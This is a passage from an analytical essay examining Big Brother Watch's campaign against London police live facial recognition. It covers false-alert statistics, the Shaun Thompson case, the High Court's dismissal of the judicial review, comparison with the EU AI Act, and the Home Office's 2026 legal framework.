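Carlo said in the same statement that police "frequently" stop innocent people because of the technology's mistakes. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Met's recent figures. From 1 January to 10 September 2024, the Met had one false alert for every 33,435 faces scanned. At that rate, the 3.51 million scans in Big Brother Watch's list would have produced about 105 false alerts. The Met recorded 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and four of those led to no contact with police.

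The periods differ because the count of scans runs to 21 November, but six extra weeks cannot explain so large a gap. Most of the improvement probably came from the higher threshold the Met adopted in July 2024. However, in Mansfield's tests the same change left about six more of every 100 listed people unrecognised.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met says that the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on how many of the people scanned were black. If half were black and errors fell at random, the chance of eight or more of the ten being black would be about 5%. If 30% were black, it would be about 1 in 600. A watchlist with many black people on it could also produce this pattern. The Met's claim would be more convincing if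 it published the ethnic make-up of the people scanned and of those on its watchlists.

On 23 February 2024, a camera near London Bridge station wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a black Londoner then aged 38, with his brother, and police stopped him. Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, which patrols the streets to keep young people away from violence, and he was on his way home from a patrol. A court had issued a warrant for his brother for breaching bail, after an allegation that the brother had caused grievous bodily harm to Thompson himself.

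The officers doubted they had the right man, but they questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He showed them a picture of his passport on his phone, and they let him go after checking police records about his brother. Big Brother Watch says the officers held him for almost 30 minutes. Carlo was monitoring the deployment and saw it happen.

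The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert. This is consistent with Thompson's case, but he still had to prove his innocence, much as Carlo describes. Her concern is less convincing as a description of typical errors today. Under the Met's current policy, an alert alone does not justify arrest, search or detention, and the force says the six people it spoke to after false alerts in the year to September 2025 each spent under five minutes with officers. However, a stricter threshold is less helpful in cases like Thompson's, because close relatives can look very alike.

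### Protest

Carlo's evidence that the cameras deter protest includes her own experience. She told the High Court that she stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced it would use live facial recognition there. She also described seeing officers stop passers-by for covering their faces. She said one officer accepted that this was legal but called it "suspicious activity". If hiding from the cameras attracts police attention, people are less free to avoid a scan than the warning signs imply.

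One campaigner's choices do not show how many other people stay at home because of the cameras. But the Met requires officers to consider any "chilling effect" before they approve a deployment, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission argues that police need a stronger justification for using the cameras at protests.

In May 2026 the Met used live facial recognition in a protest operation for the first time, at the Unite the Kingdom march organised by the far-right activist Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, known as Tommy Robinson. According to its log, the Met scanned about 13,100 faces at King's Cross that day and made three arrests. It classed the deployment as an event operation, which under its policy requires intelligence of a likely threat to public safety.

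### The West End in 2026

In June 2026, Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, revived the West End plan. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the Metropolitan Police promised fixed cameras across the West End and Soho by December and a faster rollout across London from 2027. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, wrote that central London would get dozens of cameras. The Met says it will move the cameras as crime patterns change, so they will not be permanent in any one place. Rowley argued that the Croydon pilot had shown the technology works. A local business group welcomed the plan and was discussing funding with the force.

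SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that Akiko Hart, Liberty's director, said the Met should pause its use of the technology until a law was in place, and that Big Brother Watch also called for a halt until then. The Met went ahead, and in late October, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) collected press reports that cameras on Oxford Street would start scanning shoppers in December.

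The Croydon pilot may be a poor guide to how fixed cameras will perform in the West End. On three days between February and July 2026, the Met's deployments at Oxford Circus scanned about 131,000 faces and led to ten arrests, or about one arrest for every 13,000 scans. The Croydon pilot led to one for every 2,700. If the fixed cameras do no better than the Oxford Circus deployments, the Met will scan nearly five times as many faces per arrest in the West End as it did in Croydon.

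## The court challenge and the demand for a law or a ban

Big Brother Watch has called for a ban on live facial recognition, for a halt to its use until Parliament legislates, and for a law that allows it within strict limits. Its staff often make these demands together, although a law allowing limited use is incompatible with a ban and would end the halt. In 2019 the group warned that rules might help the technology survive, calling regulation a "life raft", but by 2026 it was proposing detailed rules itself.

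### A ban, a halt or strict limits

In October 2023, 65 MPs and peers called for an "immediate stop" to live facial recognition, and Big Brother Watch later cited the call as evidence of cross-party support. The word "stop" is useful for a coalition because people who want a permanent ban and people who only want Parliament to vote first can both sign.

Big Brother Watch has called for halts of different lengths. In March 2025, Rebecca Vincent wanted one until Parliament legislated. On 4 December 2025, according to Big Brother Watch, Carlo said ministers should "immediately stop" widespread use "pending the outcome" of their consultation. The BBC's report, which the group reposted, described a pause for the length of the consultation. That pause would have lasted ten weeks, a halt until the government announced its decision would have lasted 11 months, and the halt Vincent wanted would still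 be in force.

Ministers did not agree to any of these demands. On 26 January 2026, with the consultation still open, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced the largest expansion of live facial recognition so far. Matthew Feeney, Big Brother Watch's advocacy manager, called the timing "especially egregious" (Big Brother Watch (2026)). The announcement made it harder to choose strict limits after the consultation, since forces would by then have bought vans and trained officers. It did not pre-empt a question Mahmood had put to the public, because the consultation asked how and when police should use the technology, not whether they should.

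The group set out its demands most fully in its submission to that consultation, which closed on 12 February 2026. It said live facial recognition "should be explicitly prohibited" and that, at a minimum, the law should match the European Union's AI Act. Its main recommendation was a "broadly prohibitive" law that would allow facial recognition only in strictly defined circumstances.

If Parliament does allow live scanning, Big Brother Watch wants these conditions:

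- Police may look only for people they suspect of sexual, violent, terrorist or burglary offences, as the Police and Criminal Evidence Act defines them. The law might also require a likely prison sentence of four years or more.
- Police must have tried every other way of finding a person before adding them to a watchlist.
- Specific intelligence must connect the person to the place where the cameras are.
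- A judge or independent body must approve the deployment beforehand or, in a genuine emergency, police must ask for approval within 24 hours.

These conditions would end live facial recognition as the Met uses it, since almost all its deployments rest on local crime figures and its watchlists hold about 17,000 images. They would also have kept David Cheneler off the watchlist, because police listed him as a registered sex offender, not as a suspect. The group would exclude victims and witnesses too, which addresses Carlo's complaint about who is on the lists.

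For retrospective searches, the group proposes the same list of offences and would restrict police to databases of known offenders, which would rule out passport photographs. It would also require police to remove innocent people's pictures from the Police National Database. The group says the database still holds hundreds of thousands of these, although the High Court ruled in 2012 that police could not keep them indefinitely. An independent body would have to approve any search that starts from a picture police did not take, such as a CCTV still. Since CCTV is a common starting point, this could mean thousands of applications a month. The group's model is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which already decides police requests for phone and internet records.

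The group would allow operator-initiated searches "only in exceptional cases", because people in the UK do not generally have to identify themselves to an officer who does not suspect them of an offence. It found that South Wales Police were almost four times as likely to scan non-white people this way as white people. More accurate software would not correct this disparity, because it lies in whom officers choose to scan. The group would also ban shops and other private bodies from scanning the public.

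### The claim against the Met

Carlo and Shaun Thompson began their judicial review on 24 May 2024, three months after police stopped Thompson because the Met's facial recognition cameras had misidentified him as his brother. Thompson argued that the stop had breached his right to private life, because the Met's policy put too few limits on who could go on a watchlist and where police could use the cameras. Carlo argued that the same policy breached her rights to free expression and assembly.

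On 4 June the Met asked them to suspend the claim while it reviewed the policy. It accepted that some passages of the policy were unclear and could make its approach look more permissive than it intended. A judge granted the suspension, and the Met published a new policy on 11 September. Holgate and Farbey record that the force had already decided on a review by 14 March, ten weeks before the claim and 20 days after Thompson's stop.

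That December the two sides agreed that the claimants would withdraw their original arguments and that Thompson would receive a payment, so no court decided whether the policy in force when police stopped him was lawful. The claimants had by then amended their case to challenge the new policy. The High Court heard it on 27 and 28 January 2026 and dismissed the claim on 21 April.

The only legal question for the judges was whether the policy left officers too much discretion. Under human rights law, a rule fails if its scope depends in practice on the will of the people applying it. The claimants did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle, and they accepted that the Met had the power to use it. A win would therefore not have produced a ban, and the Met could have rewritten its policy again, as it did in 2024.

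The claimants mainly argued that the policy let police use facial recognition in "virtually any" busy part of London, relying on calculations by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London. The argument has some force, because a policy that broad would do little to limit where police could use the technology.

Holgate and Farbey replied that a power can be broad without being arbitrary. A rule that let police scan every high street on Saturdays, for example, would be very broad but would leave officers little discretion. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the Met's policy controls that discretion by combining three permitted types of deployment, criteria for the watchlist and the location, senior authorisation, and a written assessment of whether each operation is proportionate. The number of people passing is not a reason for choosing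 a place, and some quiet areas qualify as hotspots while many busy ones don't.

The claimants also objected that officers could use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot. The judges took this to mean the force's collective knowledge, applied alongside crime data, and called the system "a far cry" from one officer's hunch. On protest, the judges relied on the requirement that officers consider any chilling effect before approving a deployment. Officers must therefore think about people like Carlo who might stay away, but they can still approve the deployment.

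The judges excluded much of Carlo's evidence or gave it no weight. They accepted that she had experience of watching deployments, but held that she had written as an advocate and that much of her evidence was opinion. They also refused to admit Utley's reports, because the reach and effectiveness of the cameras were irrelevant to whether the policy was lawful. They did not find that Carlo had misreported what she saw, or that Utley's calculations were wrong.

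The ruling leaves several of her objections undecided. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not weigh the scanning of millions of people against the arrests it produced. The claimants also did not bring a claim under equality law, though the judges said they were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful. The judges described the cameras as "generally moveable rather than fixed", and did not have to decide whether a lasting network across the West End would be justified. They said that the merits of the technology were not their concern.

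Losing claimants can ask the Court of Appeal to take the case, as Ed Bridges did successfully.

### Carlo's claim about a "democratic or legal basis"

In her December 2025 statement, Carlo said police had used facial recognition "absent a democratic or legal basis for a decade". Her claim that there was no legal basis is wrong as a general statement. Less than two months later, her barrister accepted in court that the Met had the power to use live facial recognition, and the judges then found its current policy adequate.

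A narrower version of the claim would be right for part of the decade, because the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in *Bridges*. The Met's payment to Thompson is weaker support, because a settlement does not establish that the Met's earlier policy was unlawful.

The "democratic" part of her objection is stronger. Ministers who answer to Parliament have funded the cameras, but Parliament has never voted on rules for them. In January 2024 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee called for a legislative framework "authorised by Parliament". The High Court's ruling does not weaken this objection, because a police force can write a lawful policy that no elected body has approved.

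### The comparison with Europe

Carlo also said that "laws in Europe protect the public against facial recognition mass surveillance". The EU's AI Act generally prohibits police from identifying people by their faces in real time in public places, but it has exceptions. Police may search for a suspect if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years and is on a list that includes murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery. They may also look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, such as abduction and trafficking, or act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. A court or independent authority must approve the use in advance, except in an emergency.

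The comparison is fair for routine scanning of shopping streets, because a Met van scanning for people on its usual watchlist could hardly meet these conditions. It is less fair if it suggests that Europeans never face such cameras. The general prohibition also does not cover retrospective searches, and it protects people only if governments obey it. Big Brother Watch itself reports that Hungary has let police use live facial recognition on people at LGBT events, in breach of the Act.

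The group's proposals also differ from the European rules. They are looser in allowing searches for burglars, since burglary is not on the EU list, and stricter in excluding victims altogether.

Carlo called Britain "an outlier in the democratic world", and the group went further in its submission, writing that the UK "stands alone" among liberal democracies in allowing widespread facial recognition without controls. The submission also describes American immigration agents scanning people's faces as they go about their daily lives. This example contradicts the claim that the UK stands alone, though Britain may still be unusual in its use of live cameras.

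### Limits instead of a ban

Other critics of the present rules disagree about how much a new law should allow. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* is close to Carlo's position. Statewatch regards facial recognition as inherently disproportionate and wants broad prohibitions on live use by police and businesses. It wants any exceptions Parliament makes to be confined to law enforcement, with an independent body able to refuse each request.

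Liberty, where Carlo used to work, has concentrated on safeguards. In February 2026 it proposed a model inspired by the AI Act, in which legislation would set out a short list of permitted purposes, uses would need independent authorisation, and the most intrusive uses would need the strongest justification. When the government promised a dedicated framework in the King's Speech, Liberty welcomed the commitment and asked for rigorous oversight. Big Brother Watch would accept similar safeguards if it cannot get a ban. Liberty has also asked the Met to pause its use of facial recognition until a law is in place, so the two groups differ more in what they ask for first than in the restrictions they would impose.

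Asress Gikay (2026), a legal academic at Brunel University, argued against the blanket bans and moratoriums that groups such as Big Brother Watch have sought, and proposed a risk-based alternative. He wants riskier searches of non-police databases to require higher levels of authorisation, and an independent body to set standards, enforce them and handle complaints. A ban treats searches for murderers and shoplifters alike, whereas tiers of authorisation can distinguish between them. This argument is convincing for retrospective searches, because police can choose which cases justify one.

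A tiered system works less well for live cameras, because they scan everyone who passes, however serious the offence. Tiers can reduce how often this happens but cannot exempt innocent people. Better authorisation will not satisfy anyone who thinks suspicionless scanning is always wrong. But anyone who would accept such scanning to find a kidnapper cannot consistently argue for a total ban, and Big Brother Watch's fallback position suggests that the group could accept some uses of this kind.

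### What the government decided

Besides police cameras, the December 2025 consultation covered voice and gait recognition, software that infers emotions, and the tracking of clothes and vehicles, according to *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, techUK. The Home Office asked how serious a harm should be before police could use such tools, and whether senior officers or an independent body should authorise their use. It also proposed merging existing regulators into one and requiring tests for bias.

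A Home Office spokesperson told Computer Weekly that wanting a specific framework was not a change of mind, and cited a parliamentary debate in November 2024. The denial is not persuasive, because in that debate the policing minister, Diana Johnson, promised only "a programme of engagement" with police and critics.

The government announced its decisions on 4 November 2026. The table sets the Home Office announcement against what Big Brother Watch had asked for.

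| Issue | Big Brother Watch's demand | Home Office announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | An Act that covers facial recognition | Promised |
| Live use | A ban, or a short list of serious offences | Allowed if "intelligence led and proportionate" |
| Choice of place | Specific intelligence about a sought person | Officers believe wanted people could be in the area |
| Approval | A judge or independent body, before each live use | Not in the announcement |
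| Regulator | One independent body with powers of enforcement | Promised, with power to seek a court injunction |
| Bias | Rules set by the regulator | Independent testing |
| Private use | A ban on scanning the public | A legal code for businesses |
| Until the law changes | A halt | More vans |

The group got much of what it wanted on institutions but little on police use of facial recognition. An injunction can stop a force only after it has broken the rules, while prior approval could prevent an unjustified deployment.

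The rule on where police may use live cameras could be strict or have almost no effect, depending on how Parliament words it. The Met's watchlists are so long that an officer could believe on almost any day that some of the people listed "could be present" in central London. If the Act requires intelligence about a particular person, the Met will have to change nearly every deployment it makes. Sarah Jones said she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Her remark gives one indication of the threshold, but it does not settle whether shoplifting and most other crimes would meet it.

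The two sides also differ over who should have these powers. Big Brother Watch would confine facial recognition to trained police and intelligence officers. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) would give powers to other public bodies too, and aims to help police adopt new surveillance technologies. According to Harkness (2026), in *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, the Guardian and Liberty reported on the day of the announcement that there were plans to use live facial recognition to find people who had overstayed their visas. A trial at Holyhead ferry port had led to three arrests in nine days. An Act of this kind would meet Carlo's demand for a democratic basis, but it would also give more officials a secure right to use the technology, much as her group feared in 2019.

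William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was more positive. In his statement of 17 November, he called the plan an important step and was pleased that the regulator would have compliance powers. He had seen forces run live deployments differently, which national standards could correct. But he asked whether the regulator would have enough money, and which safeguards would be in the Act and which in a code of practice. The second question matters a good deal to Carlo's case, because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than an Act.

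The framework is due to go into the Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote. Police use has continued to grow. On 20 November Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised a trial of facial recognition on handheld devices by 100 Met officers, saying it allowed "intrusive scans" without consent. Five days later MPs opened an inquiry into police technology. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) says they will examine whether tools such as live facial recognition are delivering the benefits that police expected.
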